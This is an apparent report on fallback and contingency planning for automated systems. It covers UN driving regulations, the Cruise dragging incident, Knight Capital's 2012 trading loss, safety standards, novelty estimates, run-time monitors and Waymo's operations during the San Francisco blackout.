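When the system stops the vehicle, it should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², though a severe failure permits harder braking. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. Passengers must then be able to get out, and automatic doors must unlock in an emergency once it is safe.

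If the manufacturer relies on a remote operator for help, passengers need an audiovisual link to the operator, and the operator needs camera views of the vehicle's interior and surroundings. The operator may not drive the shuttle but, once it has stopped, may request that it move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left.

Under the regulation, the shuttle may leave its safe state only after the system's self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A manufacturer could therefore let a car with a failing camera resume driving on the basis of self-checks alone, so an assessor would want to know which faults those checks can miss.

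### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a person sits behind the wheel as a fallback and may do something else. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The text published by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, and to hand the driving over safely. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the system must be able to stop the car.

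The takeover request is called a "transition demand". The system must escalate it within four seconds and must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure requires it to act immediately. During the manoeuvre, the car stays in its lane where it can detect the markings, switches on its hazard lights and aims to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². This is below the regulation's 5 m/s² threshold for an imminent collision risk, so other drivers should usually have time to react.

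The regulation at first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. If the car holds that speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 167 metres during the request and 35 while braking, or about 200 in total. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a vehicle-regulation tracking website, records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 361 metres during the request and 163 while braking, or about 520 in total. The driver still has ten seconds to respond, but the car must be able to keep operating with the fault for about half a kilometre.

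Ten seconds may also be too short for a driver to take back control safely, a concern Britain's Department for Transport has raised. Somebody absorbed in a film has to work out what is happening before steering. The regulation therefore requires the car to suspend other activities on its own displays as soon as the request begins. This does not reach a driver who is reading a book or asleep, so the automatic stop has to work without any help from the driver.

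### What the UN rules of 2026 accept as a safe state

The June 2026 rules replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". They cover two kinds of automated feature. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that ADSF-1 features rely on a "fallback user" who resumes control on request, while ADSF-2 features do not. If no fallback user is available, or the user does not respond, a car using an ADSF-1 feature must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

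The new word is more modest. A stationary car on a hard shoulder is at less risk than a moving one with a failed sensor, but nobody can show that its risk is the lowest possible. Standards writers had already dropped that claim. In January 2020, BSI's definition required a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised"; by June, it required only a stable, stopped condition that would "reduce the risk of a crash".

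The rules set out when a car must reach this condition, but leave how it does so and where it should end up to guidance. Under the proposed text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on and possibly its hazard lights flashing. Examples of acceptable end states are stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. The guidance is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum was to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. Even if adopted, it will not create new obligations.

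Stopping in the lane and reaching a parking spot are very different results, and accepting both creates a problem that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had examined under the older term. Under the levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering body, a person must be ready to take over at level 3, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition on its own. If that condition is the best stop the system can manage, every system that can stop meets it. A car that can only halt in its lane would count as level 4 because it can't do any better, and level 3 would disappear.

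The article proposes distinguishing an "attainable" condition from an "expected" one. The expected condition depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not on the automated driving system. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, nobody could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car cannot tell whether the shoulder is clear, a stop in the lane may be the best attainable condition. But because the car is otherwise sound and the road has a shoulder, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, which the system has failed to reach.

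The main difficulty, which the article acknowledges, is deciding where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Still, the distinction is useful to an assessor because the applicant cannot lower the standard by fitting fewer sensors. It also prevents a manufacturer from recording every stop in a lane as a success, though some of these stops may be acceptable.

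The UN's experts have not settled the matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal that both kinds of feature must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the experts later recommended dropping an explanation of how the two might differ and leaving the subject for the next phase of work. A British paper of September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, still listed three open questions: how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow a stop. The rules also don't define an unsafe stopping place, which affects what manufacturers have to report.

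### When stopping is the riskier choice

Where a failing car stops affects its risk of a collision, as an example with invented figures shows. A car with a damaged sensor can stop immediately in a live lane or drive slowly for 300 metres to the shoulder. In the lane, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and a recovery crew needs 20 minutes to clear it. The chance of a collision in that time is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If driving to the shoulder carries a 0.1% risk of a collision, and the small risk once there is ignored, stopping in the lane is about twenty times as likely to end in a collision.

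The result depends on the car's remaining ability and the time it will take to clear the lane, and the car may not have good estimates of either. If the damage is worse than the software estimates and the true risk of limping is 5%, the car should have stopped where it was. If a crew is only five minutes away, the risk of stopping falls to about 0.5%, so a company could make its fallback safer by paying for more crews, without changing the software. The calculation also assumes that a crew is free, which is doubtful when many cars stop together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

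Severity can also change the choice. A rear-end collision at 100 km/h is likely to be far worse than a scrape against a barrier at 15 km/h, so comparing only probabilities makes stopping in a live lane look safer than it is. An applicant who proposes stopping in the lane as the standard response should compare both the probability and the severity of collisions for each option, and give the source of each figure. The assessor decides separately how many trials are needed to support those figures.

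### A drone, a ship and an insulin pump

A car that has stopped can normally stay stopped. For some other systems, standing still is impossible, or only postpones the danger.

A drone that loses its radio link may otherwise be working perfectly, so its fallback has to replace the missing instructions. It can hover and wait, climb to regain the signal, return to its starting point, land at a place chosen beforehand, or end the flight on the spot, perhaps under a parachute. Hovering resembles a car's stop, except that it runs down the battery. Returning can fail if there is a crane in the drone's straight-line path, or if it took off from a boat that has since moved. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of small drone to have a "reliable and predictable" way to recover the link or end the flight with less effect on other people.

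Predictability matters because air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft out of the way of a drone that nobody can command. They can do this if they know its route, so an adequate route that the controller already has is probably better than an ingenious one that the drone works out by itself. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can also send the code 7400, which signals a lost link. These arrangements fail if the drone does not do what its operator said it would do. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland and did not follow its programmed procedure. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. Testing the lost-link response therefore means switching off the link in flight as well as checking that the operator has filed a route. The tests also have to cover jamming, since an attacker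 can trigger the lost-link response by blocking the signal.

Unlike a drone, a large ship in a traffic lane has plenty of energy on board but cannot stop quickly. Even after its engines go astern it may travel a mile or more, and once it has lost its speed it drifts with the wind and current. Anchoring depends on the depth and the seabed, and the international collision regulations require vessels to avoid it as far as practicable in a traffic separation scheme, which keeps opposing traffic in separate lanes. A better fallback may be to keep steering slowly along the lane, warn nearby ships, and leave the lane where there is room. This requires propulsion and steering that still work after the first fault, so a ship needs fail-operational equipment for much of what a car could do by braking.

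That equipment failed on the container ship *Dali*, which had a full crew and two pilots aboard, when it lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024. The ship drifted into the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six road workers. Dropping an anchor did not prevent the collision, but the pilots' call for help let police stop traffic before the bridge fell, which must have saved lives. On an uncrewed ship, the system or a remote operator would have to make that call in the same few minutes, without the ship's main power.

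The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been preparing a code for "maritime autonomous surface ships". Drafts use the terms "operational envelope", which roughly corresponds to an operational design domain, and "fallback state". Under the timetable that the IMO's safety committee agreed in 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026. A mandatory code is to follow by July 2030 and take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, owners of autonomous ships depend on national authorities and on exemptions from rules written for ships with crews, so the required response to a ship adrift in a traffic lane may differ between countries.

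Some medical devices perform a function the patient cannot do without. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose for a person with type 1 diabetes. If the sensor fails and the pump stops, the patient can become dangerously ill within hours. If the pump keeps adjusting the dose from false readings, it may give too much insulin, which can be dangerous sooner. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G handles this through degraded operation. When it cannot rely on its automatic mode, it delivers insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, then returns to the rates the patient and doctor have programmed.

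The fixed rate will be wrong for somebody who has just eaten or gone for a run, but it is less likely to be dangerously wrong. Like a takeover request in a car, the accompanying alarm works only if the person responds, and the patient may be asleep. A hospital ventilator leaves even less room for compromise. Its state is safe only if the patient keeps breathing, so it needs a battery, a loud alarm and a nurse close by with a hand-operated bag.

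### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco while carrying out a fallback that is usually the right one. At about 9:30 p.m., she was crossing near Fifth and Market Streets against the signal when a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

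The car then moved again because its software had classified the impact as a side collision, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles per hour before its final stop. Firefighters freed her, and she survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the data for Cruise, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side, but the software failed to classify or track her correctly. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would have investigated before driving on. The software had also recorded the impact, but it did not account for uncertainty about what was under the car.

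Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, which was over in seconds. The first video the car sent to Cruise's remote assistance centre lasted about three seconds and showed the impact but not the dragging. A longer clip that staff received later that evening also ended too early to show it. By the next morning, Cruise had the full recording. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials that day.

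At those meetings with federal, state and city officials, Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection probably prevented several of the officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The company's statements to the press described how the car had braked but left out the dragging. Its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also omitted it.

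California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The department learned of the second movement from another agency and obtained the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind.

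The penalties were mostly for what Cruise had failed to disclose. In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, fined it $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September, and in November the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three total about $2.1 million, which was minor compared with the loss of the permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

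Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure to disclose more to poor leadership, misjudgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators than to a plan to deceive. Either way, people spoke and acted before establishing what had happened to the woman, so the notification part of the response had the same flaw as the automatic part. A contingency plan could require somebody to watch the full recording before the company describes an accident to anyone, and to correct any earlier account in writing.

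The case is also a useful test of the fallback rules. The European Commission's 2022 regulation, which did not apply in California, requires a car that has been in an accident to aim both to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It also requires confirmation of safety before the car resumes normal operation. A pullover after the first stop is arguably part of the manoeuvre rather than a return to normal operation, in which case a car could drag somebody in much the same way before confirmation was required. The duty to choose the safest possible place should prevent this, but only if the car has detected the person underneath it.

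Every fallback relies on the system's own picture of events, which may be wrong because of the same event that made the fallback necessary. The invented figures for the car in the live lane show roughly how certain the system must be before it moves again. Pulling over reduced the risk of another collision from about 2% to 0.1%, so if the harms are equally bad, moving is the worse choice when the chance that somebody is trapped under the car exceeds about 1.9%. It is hard to see how a manufacturer could justify a lower estimate after an impact that the software cannot fully explain. A remote operator could check the cameras while the car waits in the lane, provided that they show the space beneath the car and somebody is free to look. Waiting one minute would add a collision risk of only about 0.1%.

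## Planning for behaviour nobody foresaw

There is an argument that nobody can plan for unforeseen behaviour. A contingency plan names a condition and a response to it, and anyone who can name a condition in advance has foreseen it. An authority that requires a plan for unforeseen events is therefore asking for the impossible, and an applicant who has to submit one anyway may well write what Clarke would call a fantasy document.

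The argument fails because the condition in a plan can be an effect of the trouble rather than its cause. The plan may set a limit, for example on how long a robot can stand still on a carriageway or how many shares a program can hold. It may name a lost function, such as braking or radio contact, whatever the reason for the loss. Or it may compare the system's behaviour with a forecast. If a robot's wheels have turned enough to carry it ten metres but its satellite position has moved only two, the mismatch triggers the plan, whether the cause is ice, a broken sensor or a child hanging on to the lid.

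Planning for unforeseen behaviour is therefore possible, but the plan can still fail. A person or a piece of software has to notice the effect while there is still harm to prevent, and the response has to be tolerable whatever the cause. A system can also misbehave without producing any effect that the plan measures. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Its software may have registered a normal speed and position until it sank.

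### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In 45 minutes one morning, its software mistakenly bought and sold so many shares that the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US markets regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

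The software at fault was a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it.

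In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. An order carrying the flag would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, and Power Peg would no longer stop sending orders once the original order had been filled.

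The first sign came at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, when an internal system began sending a group of staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, the eighth server began sending orders to the exchanges rapidly and continuously. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customer orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show account limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources,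 staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, possibly because they blamed that code for the fault, though the SEC does not say why. Customers' orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse.

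A plan that responded to harmful effects, whatever their cause, could have stopped this even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If they built up evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. A control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in would also have worked. The SEC criticised Knight for having neither this control nor an automatic link to firm-wide limits, and wrote that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a rule that let a technician stop SMARS after five minutes might have saved most of the money.

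Knight had a warning before the failure, though the right trigger is easy to identify in hindsight. In October 2011 one of its trading desks went on using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The SEC objected that Knight's changes aimed only to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". An assessor can look for the same weakness by asking what an applicant changed after its last unforeseen event, and whether that change would catch the same effect if it had a different cause.

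The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Choosing a response without a diagnosis

Undoing the latest change is a common and usually sensible first response to a software fault. It failed at Knight because the restored code was running under different conditions. Orders carrying the reused flag kept arriving, and they triggered behaviour in the old code that nothing had triggered just before the change.

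When nobody knows the cause, it seems best to start with a response that is easy to reverse and preserves the evidence. Disconnecting SMARS would have met both conditions. It would have delayed some customers' orders. An abrupt halt can also disturb a market, which is why the European trading rules require an orderly shutdown, but here the router itself was moving share prices. If the team still wanted to remove the new code, it could have tried one server first, which would have raised the number of faulty servers from one to two instead of eight.

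The standard response for a driverless car is to stop, but stopping can cause harm that the car does not detect. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco had counted at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later raised the figure to 74. Nobody definitively showed that anyone was harmed as a result. Some of the cars had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, which reduced their crash risk but held up a fire engine.

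Koopman and Widen suggest dealing with unforeseen events through fixed constraints on behaviour. For example, a car would leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. Other cars would avoid a street where one robotaxi is already stuck. Such constraints suit unforeseen events well because the developer does not have to foresee why the fire engine is there or why the first car stopped. But each constraint still requires somebody to have thought of the people outside the car who might suffer. The constraints also have to apply to the fallback itself, since the Cruise car was carrying out its fallback when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

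### What the standards ask a developer to produce

ISO 21448, the car standard on hazards caused by a design's limits, sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. An ISO draft of the standard calls the unknown hazardous scenarios "Area 3". The aim is to shrink this area until the chance of meeting another such scenario is "sufficiently low", according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* from ASAM, a standards body for automotive testing.

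Under the published text, ISO (2022), the developer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. A validation target, such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour, then makes the criterion testable. For unknown scenarios, the developer must provide the results of this validation and an evaluation of the remaining risk. The 2022 edition also added a clause on what to observe in the field after release and how to evaluate and resolve problems. The standard does not cover component faults or cyberattacks.

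Most of this is evidence that surprises will be rare, and it gives little guidance on what to do when one happens. Koopman and Widen also doubt that a developer can always produce such evidence before release. Hazards may have a "heavy-tailed" distribution, with a very large number of kinds that each occur very rarely. Testing removes the common ones but may leave much of the total risk. They acknowledge that ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release, but object that it still assumes the risk is reasonable on the first day.

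UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, relies more on what happens after release. The developer must produce a safety case, and the standard provides long lists of subjects to consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition, describes these lists as non-exhaustive and its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so working through every item does not show that a developer has thought of everything.

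UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators* to catch what the lists miss. Each indicator consists of a measurement and a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The delivery company might claim that its robots seldom block a carriageway, and set a threshold of two blockages per thousand trips. If the rate exceeds two, the claim is false, and the company has to find out why and act, with options ranging from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet. The indicator measures an effect, so it works even when nobody has thought of the cause.

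An indicator can also stay within its threshold when the claim it monitors is false, and a large safety case contains more claims than a company can feasibly measure. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely only on *lagging* indicators, which count accidents and other events after they happen. They also need *leading* indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which may warn of an accident. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, concede that a warning may still come too late for staff to respond. They also propose a check on the indicators themselves, though it works only after an accident, when somebody may already have been hurt. If none of the lower-level indicators had crossed its threshold before the accident, the company learns that its warnings do not cover that kind of event.

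NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to AI systems generally, including software agents. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) comes closest to asking for a contingency plan for the unforeseen. One item calls for procedures to "respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk when it is identified". Others call for someone to have the responsibility and means to deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for a demonstration that the system can fail safely when operating "beyond its knowledge limits".

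NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, suggests that organisations monitor their systems continually, review their response plans regularly, verify that they can switch off a critical system, keep material for investigators, and set criteria for putting the system back into use. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST is revising the framework. Because the guidance sets no thresholds, an organisation could have excellent procedures for responding to a newly identified risk and still be very slow to identify one.

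Organisations can turn the framework into an ordinary response plan. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, combines it with NIST's guide to computer security incidents and sets out five phases in order: preparation; detection and analysis; containment; eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Following this order literally could cause trouble. At Knight, staff analysed the problem before containing it, and the losses continued throughout. When harm is growing by the minute, staff need to take the first containment step as soon as the trigger is met and do the analysis afterwards.

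### Estimating how many surprises remain

A company can estimate from its own records how often it will meet something new. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the company has logged N events and sorted them into types, and N1 types have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is N1/N.

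If one event is removed from the log at random, the chance that its type appears nowhere in the rest is N1/N, because this happens only when the event was the single example of its type. The removed event stands in for the next one to arrive. If events are independent and type i has probability p_i, the average value of N1/N is the sum over all types of p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1), which is exactly the chance that an event following N − 1 others will be of a new type.

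In an invented example, a robotaxi company has logged 2,000 interventions, meaning occasions when its staff had to help a car. Sixty types of intervention appear in the log only once, so the estimated chance that the next intervention will be of a new type is 60/2,000, or 3%. At 500 interventions a day, that is about 15 a day of types the company has never recorded. Chance alone could easily move the estimate to 2% or 4%, but new types would still occur every day. A plan that provides for only one emergency meeting a year to discuss unforeseen behaviour would therefore be badly inadequate.

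The rate should fall as the log grows, since 2,000 interventions cover only four days, but it may fall slowly if many types are rare. Suppose 1,000 rare types each account for one intervention in 100,000 and together make up 1% of the total. After 100,000 interventions, or 200 days, the company will still not have seen about 37% of these types, and nearly two new ones will appear each day.

A type that is new to the log may have been foreseen. The engineers may have listed a burning tyre as a hazard years before one first caught fire. The company can correct for this by counting only the single occurrences that were missing from its hazard analysis. If 12 of the 60 were missing, the estimate falls to 0.6%, or three a day. That figure is closer to what an assessor wants to know, and is also a test of how good the hazard analysis was.

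The company can influence the result by how it defines event types. If it files a fallen tree, a street parade and a burst water main together as "obstruction", three types that each occurred once disappear from the count. An assessor should therefore ask who defined the types and when, and perhaps have a second person sort a sample of the log. The estimate also covers only events that somebody noticed and recorded, and it doesn't measure how harmful new ones will be, so one unrecorded near miss may matter more than fifteen strange but harmless stops a day.

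The method assumes that future events will come from the same source as the logged ones. A new city breaks this assumption, because its streets, weather and customs may produce types of event that could not occur in the old cities. New software also breaks it by removing some kinds of behaviour and introducing others, as Knight's update did. Even without such changes, one storm can cause a hundred similar interventions in an afternoon, which makes the log look more complete than it is. Attackers are the worst case because they can look for situations the system has never encountered, so the frequency of past events does not predict what they will do next.

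### Monitors that look for the unfamiliar

A *run-time monitor* is software that checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a system should itself check whether it is still within its certified bounds. It would carry a description of its parts and how they should behave, and another of the safety limits taken from its certification. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can identify this as a malfunction, and may rely on other sensors or notify the operator. Fisher and colleagues point out that it is often harder to recognise a sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings.

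This kind of monitor works well for limits that somebody can write down. Unfamiliar scenes are more difficult, because a system trained on examples may not detect that anything is unfamiliar. Koopman and Widen describe how a vision system trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and so would not flag the worker as unfamiliar.

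Researchers have built detectors that use a neural network's output to judge whether its input is unfamiliar. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant tested one on a network trained to recognise ten categories of small pictures, such as frogs and lorries. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures, then showed it pictures from a different collection. It missed 4.3% of these, while an earlier method missed 34.7%.

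A detector with a detection rate of almost 96% and a false alarm rate of 5% would be useless in a car, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second would set off a false alarm every two seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours of driving would mean wrongly flagging no more than one picture in 3.6 million. Newer detectors are better, and a monitor can wait for several suspicious pictures in a row before it reacts, but waiting uses up time in which the car could be braking.

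Even a much better monitor will produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car meets unfamiliar situations once every 1,000 hours on average, and that its monitor detects 90% of them but raises a false alarm once every 20 hours. In 10,000 hours it will catch nine of the ten and raise 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. If every alarm makes the car stop in its lane, the company is accepting 500 needless stops for nine useful ones, and some of the needless stops will be dangerous.

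The response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. A single alarm might make the car slow down and leave more room, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The car would stop only if another sign appeared, such as an unexplained impact or a position that contradicted the forecast. An applicant who relies on a monitor should report both its detection rate and its number of false alarms per hour of driving, from tests on situations that the monitor's developers did not choose. The detection rate is not enough by itself, because a monitor that sounded the alarm constantly would have a perfect one.

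### Waymo's new cities

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had expanded to 15 American cities by August 2026. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep encountering unexpected situations that they have "no script to handle".

Such growth makes a company's average figures misleading. Suppose a fleet needs 480 interventions a day in cities where it already operates, 1% of them of a new type, and 20 a day in a city it has just entered, 15% of them of a new type. The average across the fleet is only about 1.6%, even though the rate is much higher in the new city, where staff have had the least practice. An authority could require the company to count interventions of a new type separately for each city and each major software release, and to run only a few cars in a new city until the count there has come down.

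## Human help, and what happens when many units need it at once

Even a good fallback usually leaves work for people. Somebody may have to tell a stopped car that the road is clear, drive it away or tow it. A company can arrange this fairly easily for one car, but it is much harder when hundreds need help on the same evening, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Who does the work

A *remote operator* is a person at a distance who advises, moves or stops the system. In *remote advice*, the car sends a question, such as whether it may pass a parked lorry, and the operator answers while the car keeps steering and braking itself. In *remote driving*, the operator steers and brakes over a radio link, so a delay of a fifth of a second matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in that time. A remote driver can handle only one car at a time, whereas an adviser who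 spends a minute on each question can look after dozens, provided the questions do not all arrive at once.

Waymo's remote staff mainly give its vehicles advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle. That team also deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the remote staff work in the Philippines. In a February blog post, Waymo (2026) said that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars across all its cities.

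The company's field crews go to the vehicles that remote staff cannot free, but police officers and firefighters often reach a stranded car first. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state for itself and the city's emergency services, describes what firefighters do when a driverless car is in their way. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the remote operator cannot move the car, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it off. These steps take firefighters away from the emergency they came for.

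Someone, like the controller of the delivery robots, also needs the authority to stop or withdraw the whole fleet. That person has to watch the total number of requests for help, because an operator who answers one car at a time may notice only that the shift is busy. The plan should also state whether an outsider, such as a fire commander, can order cars out of an area.

### One event, many vehicles

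A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables many units, or a system and its backup, at the same time. It can make a plan that works well for single vehicles fail for a fleet. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,500 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment, and that the company has enough crews to help ten at once. If the cars get stuck independently, the average is one or two at a time, and the chance of more than ten is below one in a million. This doesn't prove that the company has enough crews, because a blackout or a bad software update can stop hundreds of cars together. The company's record of single stoppages contains almost no information about how often that will happen.

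Backups have the same weakness. If two radio links are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. Engineers often correct for shared causes with a *beta factor*, the share of each link's failures that also affect the other. With a beta factor of 5%, both links are down about 0.06% of the time, six times as much. An assessor who sees two links in an application should therefore ask whether they use the same masts, cables and power supply.

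### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

Waymo's fullest account is a filing of 30 January that answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car first requests confirmation from a remote operator that it may go, and waits for the answer. For several hours this caused no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood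 waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

The city's records show earlier trouble. The first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so other engines could get through. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon another stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. the city sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and told driverless-car companies to keep away. A Waymo blocked one of the fire crews anyway, and at 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

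Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were busy, with emergency calls about 40% above the daily average and calls to the fire department 58% above, according to SFMTA. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. "They complied," Lurie said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It is unclear whether Waymo had decided to suspend service before he called.

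The outage increased the need for help and reduced the help available. It knocked out traffic lights at junctions the cars had to cross and cut power at Waymo's own sites. It also kept firefighters busy with people stuck in lifts, when crews might otherwise have been free to move cars. If a plan relies on the fire service as a last resort, the event that strands the cars can also make firefighters unavailable.

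### Why the counts differ

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised the event as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but that number almost certainly counts stops rather than cars. Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo argues that the total therefore does not measure its effect on traffic.

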